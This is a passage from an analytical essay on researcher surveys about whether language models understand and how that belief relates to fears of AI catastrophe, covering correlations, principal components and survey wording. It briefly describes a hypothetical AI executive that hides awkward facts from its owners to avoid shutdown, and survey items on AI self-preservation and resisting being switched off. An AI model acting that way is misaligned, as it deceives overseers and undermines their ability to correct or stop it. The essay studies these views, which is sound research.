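The limit of 0.28 rules out much of what the overall percentages alone would allow, such as a field in which almost none of the doubters find a catastrophe plausible. But it doesn't settle whether doubters see less risk. Believers are more than twice as likely as doubters to find a catastrophe plausible in the top row, while doubters are ahead by about as much in the bottom row.

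The link's absence from the list also doesn't mean that it is trivial. Optimism about the effects of NLP research isn't paired with the catastrophe item on the list either, yet 32% of the optimists and 60% of the pessimists found a catastrophe plausible. Despite this gap of 28 percentage points, φ is only about −0.20 because so few respondents were pessimists.

The limit is approximate because the team calculated ρ from the full range of answers, and collapsing them into yes and no would change the value somewhat. The limit also applies only to the people who responded. Even if the 327 respondents had been a random sample, a correlation of 0.28 among them would be compatible with anything from about 0.18 to 0.38 among all active authors.

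### Which beliefs cluster together

Michael and colleagues also used principal component analysis to look for larger sets of opinions that go together. For example, a school might have every pupil's marks in ten subjects. Pupils who do well in physics tend to do well in maths and chemistry too, so one combined score that gives those three subjects a lot of weight can capture much of the difference between pupils. Principal component analysis finds the combined score on which the pupils differ most, then a second score, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. A subject's weight in a score is called its loading.

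The team applied this to the 32 opinions and details such as respondents' gender and employer. They named the first four components themselves and listed the five heaviest loadings for each. The understanding item has the heaviest loading (+0.36) on the first component, "scaling maximalism". The other four are for the belief that models trained on more than text could understand language and the rejection of three claims: that carbon emissions are a major concern, that the field focuses too much on scale, and that linguistic structure is necessary.

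The catastrophe item is among the top five on the third component, "deep learning pessimism", with a loading of +0.25. People who score high on this component tend to think that research on explaining and interpreting models is on the wrong track, that most NLP research has dubious scientific value and that the field won't do the world good. The item is not in the top five on the first component or on the second, "concern about fast progress", where the statements about AGI have the heaviest loadings.

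The catastrophe item ranks high on the third component rather than the first, which suggests that a high opinion of language models isn't the main reason people fear catastrophe. A researcher who thinks that the field does poor science and can't explain its own systems may not trust it to keep those systems safe.

I would not put much weight on this. The fifth-heaviest loading on "scaling maximalism" is 0.26 in size, so the catastrophe item could load that heavily there without appearing in the top five. That would match its loading on the third component. The first component also accounts for only 11.7% of the variation between respondents, and the third for only 5.2%. Doubt about understanding isn't among the top five items on "deep learning pessimism", so the analysis doesn't show that doubters are more worried either.

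### Differences between women and men

Women were more likely than men to doubt that language models understand, but also more likely to find a catastrophe plausible, which contradicts the common assumption more directly. Among women, 37% agreed with the understanding item, compared with 58% of men, and 46% agreed with the catastrophe item, compared with 36% of all respondents, which implies roughly 32% of men.

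It doesn't follow that the doubters within each group were more worried. Among 100 women who answer in these proportions, all 37 who believe that language models could understand language might be among the 46 who find a catastrophe plausible, leaving only 9 of the 63 doubters who find it plausible. Among 100 men, all 32 who find a catastrophe plausible could be among the 58 believers. Believers would then be more worried than doubters within each group, even though women are less likely than men to be believers and more likely to be worried. Statisticians call inferring individuals' beliefs from group averages the ecological fallacy.

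We can also estimate how much the difference between women and men contributes to the missing correlation. If the two beliefs were unrelated among women and also unrelated among men, the gap between the groups would produce an overall correlation of about −0.02, which is far too small to detect in a survey of this size. It is so small because men outnumbered women by 218 to 81 and opinions differed much more within each group than between them.

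Members of underrepresented minorities were even more likely to agree with the catastrophe item, at 53%. Michael and colleagues suggest that women and minorities may be more pessimistic because technology has already harmed them disproportionately. If so, they have a reason to worry whether or not language models understand anything. The team gives no figure for how minority respondents answered the understanding item.

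### The trouble with the word "decisions"

The catastrophe item drew a lot of criticism from respondents. Some objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because every supposed decision by a program goes back to people's choices about its training data, design, testing and deployment.

This objection could create a correlation between the two items even if doubters and believers saw the same risk. Suppose 18 of 50 believers in understanding and 18 of 50 doubters think AI could plausibly play a part in a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. All 18 believers agree with the catastrophe item, but six of the 18 doubters disagree with it because they reject the idea that software decides anything. Agreement would then be 36% among believers and 24% among doubters, with a φ of 0.13. That correlation would be statistically significant in a sample of 327, and a reader would naturally conclude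 that doubters see less risk.

We don't know how many respondents answered this way. People who object to the word "decisions" probably doubt more often that language models understand, since both positions involve reluctance to describe software in mental terms. A future survey could avoid the problem by asking about catastrophes that result from the use of AI.

Other critics thought all-out nuclear war was too high a threshold and said they would have agreed with a milder version. The team concludes that 36% understates how many researchers were seriously concerned about harm from AI. Someone who fears that automated systems will entrench discrimination across whole societies could still answer "disagree" and look unconcerned.

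Michael and colleagues also suggest that some people may answer to show which side they are on. A researcher who is tired of hearing about AGI might disagree with any statement that sounds like something an AGI enthusiast would say. If both the understanding item and the catastrophe item sounded like that in 2022, such answers would also raise the correlation. They think it best to treat the answers as something between sincere beliefs and signals of this kind.

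### An old survey that nobody has repeated

The team collected its last answers about five months before ChatGPT was released. In the 2023 version, the team warned that opinions might have changed and mentioned other researchers' argument that GPT-4 was a step towards AGI.

The correlation may have changed along with the percentages. Suppose many of the doubters who weren't worried about catastrophe have since started using chatbots every day and now accept that language models can understand language, but are no more worried than before. A larger share of the remaining doubters would then be worried, and a smaller share of the believers would be. The correlation would fall even though nobody had changed their mind about the risk.

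Nobody appears to have repeated the survey. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still cited it as evidence that the field was split on understanding. The closest later survey, by Højer and colleagues in 2025, asked about intelligence rather than understanding. Respondents most often associated intelligence with generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, none of which settles whether a model understands what it reads. Only 16.2% saw developing intelligent systems as a research goal, and they were more likely than the others to call current systems intelligent.

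*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) criticizes earlier surveys for not examining the beliefs that lead people to be sceptical about AI safety. Michael and colleagues had already collected the answers needed to examine one of those beliefs. They would only have to publish one more number, the correlation between that belief and the catastrophe item in 2022.

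## From doubting understanding to doubting catastrophe

A person who doubts that language models understand could reach a low risk estimate by the following argument:

1. Language models do not understand.
2. A system that does not understand cannot become generally capable.
3. Only a generally capable system could cause a catastrophe.
4. So the risk of an AI catastrophe is low.

None of the surveys covered here asked respondents about the whole argument, but several researchers asked about individual steps. The steps are also different kinds of claim. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on opinions about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, divides such premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Whether language models understand depends partly on how "understand" is defined, while whether a system without understanding can do most jobs is a factual question that people can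 answer by building one.

### From understanding to capability

In 2022, 49% of the NLP researchers who took a side denied that any text-only model could understand language. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer and colleagues asked researchers a different question. They listed criteria for intelligence and asked which ones current systems based on language models lacked. At most 36% ticked language understanding, yet 71% declined to call the systems intelligent, so at least 35% declined without ticking language understanding. But an unticked box is weak evidence that a respondent thought the systems met that criterion, since 47% also left "embodiment" unticked, and a chatbot has no body.

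A lack of understanding could limit what a system can do by making it fail at unfamiliar problems. A pupil who has memorised worked examples without grasping them can pass a test of similar problems, but fails when the teacher changes the set-up. A generally capable system would meet changed set-ups constantly, and many researchers thought that language models lacked the abilities needed to handle them. Of Højer and colleagues' respondents, 59% ticked reasoning as lacking, 55% ticked adaptability and 54% ticked generalisation, meaning success with new kinds of data and situations.

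While 29% of respondents called current systems intelligent, 40% thought future systems using similar technology would be, and the share who strongly disagreed fell from 31% for current systems to 16% for future ones. Among senior researchers, 77% did not call current systems intelligent, while 56% of students did. Computational linguists were among the most sceptical, with 86% not calling current systems intelligent. Højer and colleagues didn't ask about risk, so their data can't show whether senior researchers or linguists also expect less danger.

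The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field and received 475 responses, two thirds from academics. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) singles out one result: 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents who thought so could still expect AGI from other methods. Slightly over 55% of all respondents chose to answer the survey's questions on reasoning. Of these, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic.

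Many of the people who doubted scaling also favoured caution. When respondents had to choose, 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing AGI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 53% of them doubted scaling and chose caution.

AI systems have since produced work that the pupil with the memorised examples could not have done. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computation with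 very little memory. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026).

Nobody had solved these problems before, so the systems can't have copied the answers from their training text. The proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and of VP ≠ VNP also come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, so fluent nonsense wouldn't have passed.

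Someone can still deny that these systems understand. Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering what a speaker intends, and a program can prove VP ≠ VNP without doing that. But the doubter then has to separate understanding from capability, and accept that a system can do some of the hardest intellectual work without understanding.

Doubters may reply that mathematics is a special case, because a program can check proofs and discard the ones that fail, but no program can do the same for a diplomat's judgements. If they are right, AI is held back by the lack of an automatic checker, and the argument no longer depends on whether the system understands. If many researchers now think this way, the correlation between belief in understanding and belief in progress towards AGI is probably weaker than the +0.42 found in 2022.

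### Catastrophe without understanding

The premise that only generally capable AI could cause a catastrophe is easiest to defend if "catastrophe" means human extinction. To kill everyone, or to take permanent control, a system would have to keep factories and power stations running and outwit the people trying to stop it. A system that excelled at only one task would probably fail as soon as people responded in a way it had not encountered.

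O'Donovan and colleagues have some evidence that researchers do connect AGI with extreme risk. Their paper analyses the UCL survey in which 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk. Besides the open question about worries, the team asked whether AGI was inevitable, without defining it. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment (getting AI to act in line with human values), compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who did not think it inevitable were much more likely to worry about hype (10%, compared with 2%).

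The link is weak despite the fivefold difference, with a φ of about 0.1, because the great majority in both groups named some other worry. The researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to say that AI should advance as quickly as possible, so they weren't more cautious overall.

If catastrophe includes disasters short of extinction, an AI system can cause one without understanding anything. A terrorist group could use a model to help design a pathogen. The model would only have to give useful answers, since the group would supply the intention. An army could deploy drones that pick targets by shape and heat, and a fault in their software could start a battle that neither side ordered.

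People can also trust a system too much. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. The system did not understand what a missile was, and it would have been far more dangerous if Petrov's superiors had connected it directly to Soviet missiles.

Researchers mention dangers like these much more often than rogue AI. In the UCL survey, nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. One respondent's main worry was that AI "does not think and has no ethics or morals", so this person saw the lack of a mind as the problem.

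The usual reply is that accidents and misuse would seldom cause extinction. Even an all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and an engineered virus would have to reach people on remote islands and in research stations to kill everyone. This reply works for questions about extinction, as in the AI Impacts surveys, but not for the catastrophe item, where the threshold was nuclear war itself. Someone who thinks that AI without understanding could start a nuclear war but could never kill everyone might agree with the catastrophe item and write 0% for extinction. The correlation between doubts about understanding and risk estimates may therefore depend on how bad an event the survey describes.

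The argument also has a gap, because its premises are about language models and its conclusion is about AI in general. If some other kind of AI came to understand, the danger would only be delayed.

Small doubts about the premises also add up. Suppose a researcher is 80% confident in each of the three premises and treats them as independent. The probability that all three are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the risk is zero when they are all true and 10% when at least one is false, the researcher should put the chance of catastrophe at 0.49 × 10%, or about 5%. This matches the median answer to most of the AI Impacts questions, even though the researcher finds each premise quite convincing.

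### What separates the worried from the unworried

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The eleven concerned participants were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and others in effective altruism. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, made forecasts and argued online. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

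The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. But three of the six people who lowered their estimates gave a reason that had little to do with the project: politicians and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

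Both groups expected AI to become highly capable. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% in the concerned group. Yet the sceptics' risk estimates were more than 150 times lower. Doubt that AI can become generally capable therefore explains almost none of the disagreement between these two groups.

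The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5%. Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI looked even less likely to change anyone's mind.

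The groups disagreed mainly about the longer term: how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. However, the concerned group gave a median probability of 40% to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute lists as an open question why the sceptics expect such a long delay between AI that can do nearly all intellectual work and AI that takes over from humans.

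The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven others to extinction. A reader of the institute's summary suggested that the groups might differ over theory because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on it, rather than because their tastes differ.

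The organisers chose people for their extreme disagreement, so the project can't show how common either view is. In February and March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed a more ordinary sample of 97 machine-learning researchers, 92 of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates put two arguments to them. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. For each argument, 55 interviewees said at some point that it was valid.

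Three quarters of the interviewees said at some point that AGI would eventually arrive. Those who thought it never would were less likely to accept Gates's arguments, and their most common reason was that they couldn't see AGI coming from current progress. People who accepted the arguments usually expected AGI, but many who expected AGI rejected at least one argument. Expecting AGI seems almost necessary for this kind of worry, but it isn't enough, as the sceptics in the forecasting project also show.

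These results are rough. Gates did not ask everyone every question, and the two people who sorted the answers into categories knew what each interviewee had said elsewhere. Of the 30 interviewees who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine ended up estimating when it would. Judging an argument valid is also different from estimating the probability of catastrophe. Gates had no standard question on whether language models understand, so the interviews cover only the later steps of the argument.

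### Correlations do not chain

People who think that language models could understand are more likely to see progress towards AGI, and people who expect AGI seem more likely to worry. Even together, these findings don't imply that believers in understanding worry more than doubters, as an invented group of 100 researchers shows.

| View of language models | Expects AGI? | Researchers | Of these, find a catastrophe plausible |
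|---|---|---|---|
| Could understand | yes | 35 | 10 |
| Could understand | no | 15 | 0 |
| Could not understand | yes | 15 | 15 |
| Could not understand | no | 35 | 5 |

Of the 50 people who believe that language models understand, 35 expect AGI, compared with 15 of the 50 doubters (φ = +0.40). Of the 50 people who expect AGI, 25 find a catastrophe plausible, compared with five of the 50 who do not expect it (φ = +0.44). Yet only 10 of the believers find a catastrophe plausible, compared with 20 of the doubters (φ = −0.22). Perhaps the doubters who expect AGI think it will come from some other method that nobody will be able to control, while most of the believers who expect it think it will go well.

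There is a formula for how far apart the possibilities are. Let *r*₁ be the correlation between belief in understanding and belief in progress towards AGI, and *r*₂ the correlation between belief in progress towards AGI and belief that a catastrophe is plausible. The correlation between understanding and catastrophe can then lie anywhere between the two values of

*r*₁*r*₂ ± √[(1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)].

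In the survey by Michael and colleagues, *r*₁ is +0.42. If *r*₂ were +0.20, a number chosen only for illustration, the product would be 0.084 and the square root 0.889, so the third correlation could be anything from about −0.81 to +0.97. The formula also holds for Spearman's ρ, as long as all three correlations come from the same people.

The reason is easier to see if each set of answers is drawn as an arrow, with the correlation between two sets equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The understanding arrow is then about 65° from the AGI arrow (a correlation of 0.42), and the catastrophe arrow is about 78° from it (a correlation of 0.20). If the understanding and catastrophe arrows are on the same side of the AGI arrow, they are only 13° apart and their correlation is +0.97. If they are on opposite sides, they are 144° apart and their correlation is −0.81.

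Two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only if their squares add up to more than 1. With *r*₁ at 0.42, *r*₂ would have to be above 0.91, more than twice the strongest correlation that Michael and colleagues found between different parts of their survey.

Suppose researchers reason as the four-step argument suggests, so that their view of understanding affects their view of catastrophe only through their expectations about AGI. The third correlation would then be roughly the product of the other two, or +0.08, which is too small for a survey of 327 people to detect reliably. So even if the argument described researchers' thinking correctly, doubters and believers might look equally worried in the results.

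### Prominent researchers in all four combinations

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, fits the common picture of an unworried doubter. In an interview with TIME in February 2024, he said that language models don't really understand the real world. That October, he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." But LeCun doesn't rely on the four-step argument, since he expects other kinds of AI to reach human-level intelligence eventually. He told TIME he isn't worried because an intelligent system need not want to take control.

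Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the same award, believes that language models understand and is very worried about AI. On 60 Minutes in October 2023, he argued that a program has to understand a sentence to predict the next word. In December 2024 he told BBC Radio 4 that there was a 10–20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. In Toronto in November 2026, according to Forbes Australia, he said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that we do not know how to control it.

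Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, thinks language models understand the world to some extent. In 2023 he cited the Othello experiment as evidence in his newsletter, The Batch. But he considers fears of extinction overblown. Later that year he wrote that he had given GPT-4 a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, told it to cut carbon emissions and pointed out that humans were the main cause. GPT-4 never used the command, and in one attempt it suggested a publicity campaign about climate change.

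Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that language models don't understand what they write, but he still worries about them. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he argued that mediocre, unreliable AI is dangerous if companies deploy it widely, and that terrorists using language models could help cause a nuclear war or a pandemic worse than COVID-19. He added that humanity might survive even this. Marcus would therefore probably count as worried on the catastrophe item but not on a question about extinction.

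All of these statements except Hinton's remarks in Toronto predate the mathematical proofs of 2026, and some of the four may have changed their minds about what language models can do. Their examples show that each combination of views is possible, but not how common each one is. Journalists look for researchers with striking opinions, and even if nine out of ten doubters were unworried, the field would still contain plenty of people like Marcus.

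## The belief that AI is a tool without goals of its own

LeCun's reason for not worrying is about the goals AI systems will have, so he could keep it even if he came to believe that language models understand a great deal. One of the AI experts Severin Field surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also separated understanding from goals. Asked about the top misconception about catastrophic risk, this expert wrote that current language models "have a broad understanding", though without depth, and "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". The expert would probably have agreed with the understanding item.

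Goals matter because of what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Systems with very different goals would tend to take some of the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, because those steps help with almost any goal. In the 2022 interviews, Vael Gates illustrated this with an AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximise profit. It notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down, so it leaves awkward facts out of the memo it sends them for approval. A program without goals would have no reason to do this, even if it understood a great deal.

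The tool view, the belief that future AI will have no goals of its own, doesn't rule out every danger. The AI chief executive got its goal from its owners, so someone could believe it has no goals *of its own* and still fear what it might do. People can also cause a catastrophe with a tool. One of Field's respondents thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another listed autonomous weapons that lead to more military confrontation. Field's survey offers the most direct published evidence on whether people who hold the tool view worry less.

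### How Field ran the survey

Field emailed 1,090 people during a fellowship at ERA, a Cambridge programme for research on AI risk, and 111 took part. Most people on the mailing list had published at NeurIPS. Field also wrote to about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the same fellowship. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only ten (about 9%) were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship. Of the 111 respondents, 87 reached the final part of the survey.

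Field had the language model Claude extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of Gates's interview transcripts, then turned the top nine into the statements. Respondents rated each from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns give each group's average rating.

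| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| 2. Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| 3. Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
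| 5. Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| 6. We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| 7. Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| 8. Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 9. Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

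None of the nine statements is specifically about language models. The tool statement is about "future AIs", so someone who is sure that today's chatbots have no goals could still disagree with it because they expect later systems to be different. One respondent similarly complained that people wrongly assume that those who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. Field also included no statement about understanding, so the survey can't show whether people who hold the tool view tend to doubt that language models understand.

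### Two clusters of beliefs

Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. In the first, people who agreed that future AI will be a tool also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. In the second, people who held the agent view, that advanced AI will develop drives such as self-preservation, also tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The statement about AI welfare (discussed in the next section) was only weakly related to either cluster.

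Respondents also said when they thought people should build AGI, and those in the tool cluster tended to want it sooner. People who wanted AGI soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who thought people should never build it. Only 7% chose "never", though, so the 1.8 comes from few people.

It is hard to tell how strongly the tool view correlates with the belief that risks are overstated, because the paper doesn't print the figure. It is presumably 0.25 or more, since Field shows the clusters as a network and draws a line between two answers only if their correlation is statistically significant and at least 0.25 in size. The appendix plots the correlations for only two statements, one about how far away AGI is and one about AI welfare, and Field refers readers to an online repository for the rest.

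Suppose the correlation is exactly 0.25 and each answer counts as either agreement or non-agreement. If 37% hold the tool view and 43% think the risks are overstated, about 59% of those who hold the tool view would think the risks are overstated, compared with about 34% of everyone else. The difference is clear, but about four in ten people who hold the tool view would still not call the risks overstated.

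Chance can also have a large effect in a sample this small. Even if Field had drawn 87 people at random, a correlation of 0.25 among them would be compatible with anything from about 0.04 to 0.44 among AI experts generally. The nine statements and the question about timing make 45 pairs, and even if all the beliefs were unrelated, about one pair would be correlated strongly enough to get a line by chance. One such pair couldn't create two whole clusters. But correlations that chance has inflated are more likely to pass the threshold for being shown, so the links are probably somewhat weaker than they look.

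### Is "overstated" a risk estimate?

P(doom) is slang for the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe. The term appears in the title of Field's paper, but Field didn't ask anyone for a probability. Another paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models how the danger from AI might affect economic growth, still describes Field's two camps as having a low and a high p(doom). The journal *AI and Ethics* later published Field's paper under a title without the term, as the reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows.

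Someone who calls the risks overstated is comparing their own estimate with what they think other people claim. Field mentions Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%. A respondent with Yampolskiy in mind could put the chance at 20%, well above the medians in the AI Impacts surveys, and still agree that the risks are overstated. Another respondent, whose colleagues all say zero, might put it at 1% and disagree.

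The answers suggest that many people made this kind of distinction. While 43% thought the risks were overstated, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. These respondents can't have used "overstated" to mean that the danger is too small to bother with.

Some of the statements also nearly repeat one another. People who think we can *always* turn off a misbehaving AI have more or less said that AI won't cause a catastrophe by escaping control, so we would expect them to tend to think the risks are overstated. The tool statement is less closely tied to that view, because a tool can still be misused or cause accidents. But it also came from the interviews in which researchers responded to Gates's arguments for taking AI risk seriously. The cluster may therefore show little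 more than that people who reject those arguments accept the usual reasons for rejecting them.

People who worry more about one danger of AI tend to worry more about others. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs surveys and builds tools for better reasoning, asked people about 16 concerns about AI. Every pair of concerns correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation. Clearer Thinking took this as evidence of a general level of concern about AI. If Field's respondents had such a general attitude, someone who found talk of AI catastrophe silly might have agreed with any dismissive-sounding statement, including that AI is a tool, without having thought much about goals.

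A survey could separate these possibilities by asking about concrete behaviour, such as how likely an AI system in 2035 is to resist being switched off when nobody has told it to resist. Respondents could give a probability of catastrophe in a separate part of the questionnaire. If the two answers were still correlated, the wording would be a less likely explanation.

### Could a few safety researchers create the pattern?

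Suppose nine academics rate the tool statement and the "overstated" statement, and every combination of 2, 3 and 4 occurs once. The correlation between their two ratings is zero. If one safety researcher who strongly disagrees with both statements joins the sample, the correlation rises to +0.38, although the academics' ratings are still uncorrelated.

Safety researchers in Field's sample might do the same. They gave the "overstated" statement an average of 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics. Ten safety researchers took part, but their averages appear to come from only seven people, because every average in their column is a whole number divided by seven, such as 1.57 (11/7) and 4.71 (33/7). No other group of ten or fewer people could have produced these numbers.

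However, these seven people averaged 2.57 on the tool statement, only about half a point below the academics' 3.09. Suppose that the tool view and the belief that risks are overstated were unrelated within each profession. Given the published averages and the overall spread of the answers, the differences between safety researchers, academics and people in industry would then produce a correlation of only about +0.08. This is about a third of the 0.25 that Field required for a line in the network.

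The same calculation gives about +0.14 for the off-switch statement and the "overstated" statement, because the safety researchers were far from the others on both. Including them could therefore account for more than half of a correlation of 0.25 between the two. These are estimates, since Field gives no averages for the few respondents outside the three professions and the group sizes have to be inferred. They suggest that the safety researchers make the statements in the tool cluster look more closely related than they are, but that something else links the tool view to the belief that risks are overstated. The correlation among the academics alone would test this directly if Field published it.

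### Are the unworried simply unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field suggests that much of the scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it. Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The terms were instrumental convergence, the AI alignment problem, scalable oversight (keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than the people checking them) and coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed).

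Many respondents didn't know these terms. In Field's detailed results, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it, though the abstract describes them as the only ones who "had heard of" it. About 16% knew a little, and the other 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of the term, or more if any of the 63% had "only heard" of it.

People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means that differences in familiarity are associated with about 5% of the variation in the answers. The tool view was also less common among people who knew the term (29%) than among the others (41%). If 87 people answered both questions, about 18 of them knew the term, and about five of those 18 held the tool view. At 41%, it would have been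 about seven, a difference of roughly two people.

The difference for scalable oversight is larger. Only 15% of those who knew the term agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But safety researchers are likely to know the term from their job, and none of the seven can have agreed with this statement. Their ratings averaged 1.29, so they added up to nine, and a single rating of 4 would have brought the total to at least ten. If all seven were among the 20 or so people who knew the term, three of the other 13 agreed, or 23%. Without the safety researchers, the gap would then shrink from 26 percentage points to 18.

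Learning about AI safety could make people worried, but worried people are also more likely to read about it, so even a solid correlation between knowledge and worry wouldn't show that the knowledge causes the worry. A researcher who worries about rogue AI will eventually come across the term "instrumental convergence", while one who finds the idea of rogue AI absurd has no reason to look for it. Both effects could be present, and researchers can't separate them with a survey that measures knowledge and worry at the same time.

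Since 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and 63% were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", at least 14% must have accepted something close to the idea without knowing its name. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about some standard machine learning concepts. This is weak evidence that worry comes from not knowing how AI systems work, just as unworried people's unfamiliarity with safety terms is weak evidence that their lack of worry comes from not knowing those terms.

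Gates's interviewees heard the arguments whether or not they already knew the terms. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates concludes that people who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were "weakly but fairly robustly" more likely to sympathise with the arguments. Gates's argument about designers' intentions was accepted by 55 interviewees, 30 of whom had never heard of AI alignment. Those 30 were a little over half of the interviewees new to the term, while nearly two thirds of those who knew it accepted the argument. Many people evidently found the argument convincing the first time they heard it, and many who knew the field still rejected it.

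Field also tried to change respondents' minds. Each read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rated the nine statements again. Three of the passages warned about dangerous technology:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, on the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims
- part of *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning about several new technologies
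- a vivid scenario of the near future from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

The fourth was a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk and served as a baseline. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but after the reading, opinions shifted only slightly towards concern, and the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

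If people were unworried only because nobody had explained the problem, an explanation should have worried them more. Field takes the lack of change as a sign that the two worldviews are robust, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that sceptics mainly lack information. But with about 22 readers for each passage, Field could have detected only a large effect, and five minutes of reading is little time to learn about the problem. Gates's interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and 51% of those who answered a follow-up email five or six months later said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. They didn't have to say in which direction, so some may have become more confident that the arguments were wrong.

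The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project barely changed their risk estimates after weeks of arguing with people who were deeply worried about AI, so unfamiliarity is an even poorer explanation for their views.

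## The belief that AI systems have minds

Pollsters seldom ask the public whether language models understand language. They are more likely to ask whether AI can think, want things or feel. Psychologists use the term "mind attribution" for how far someone credits an AI system with such mental qualities. In a 2023 survey of American adults, people who saw little mind in AI worried more about it, contrary to the usual assumption that doubters worry less, though this may be because of what the researchers counted as having a mind.

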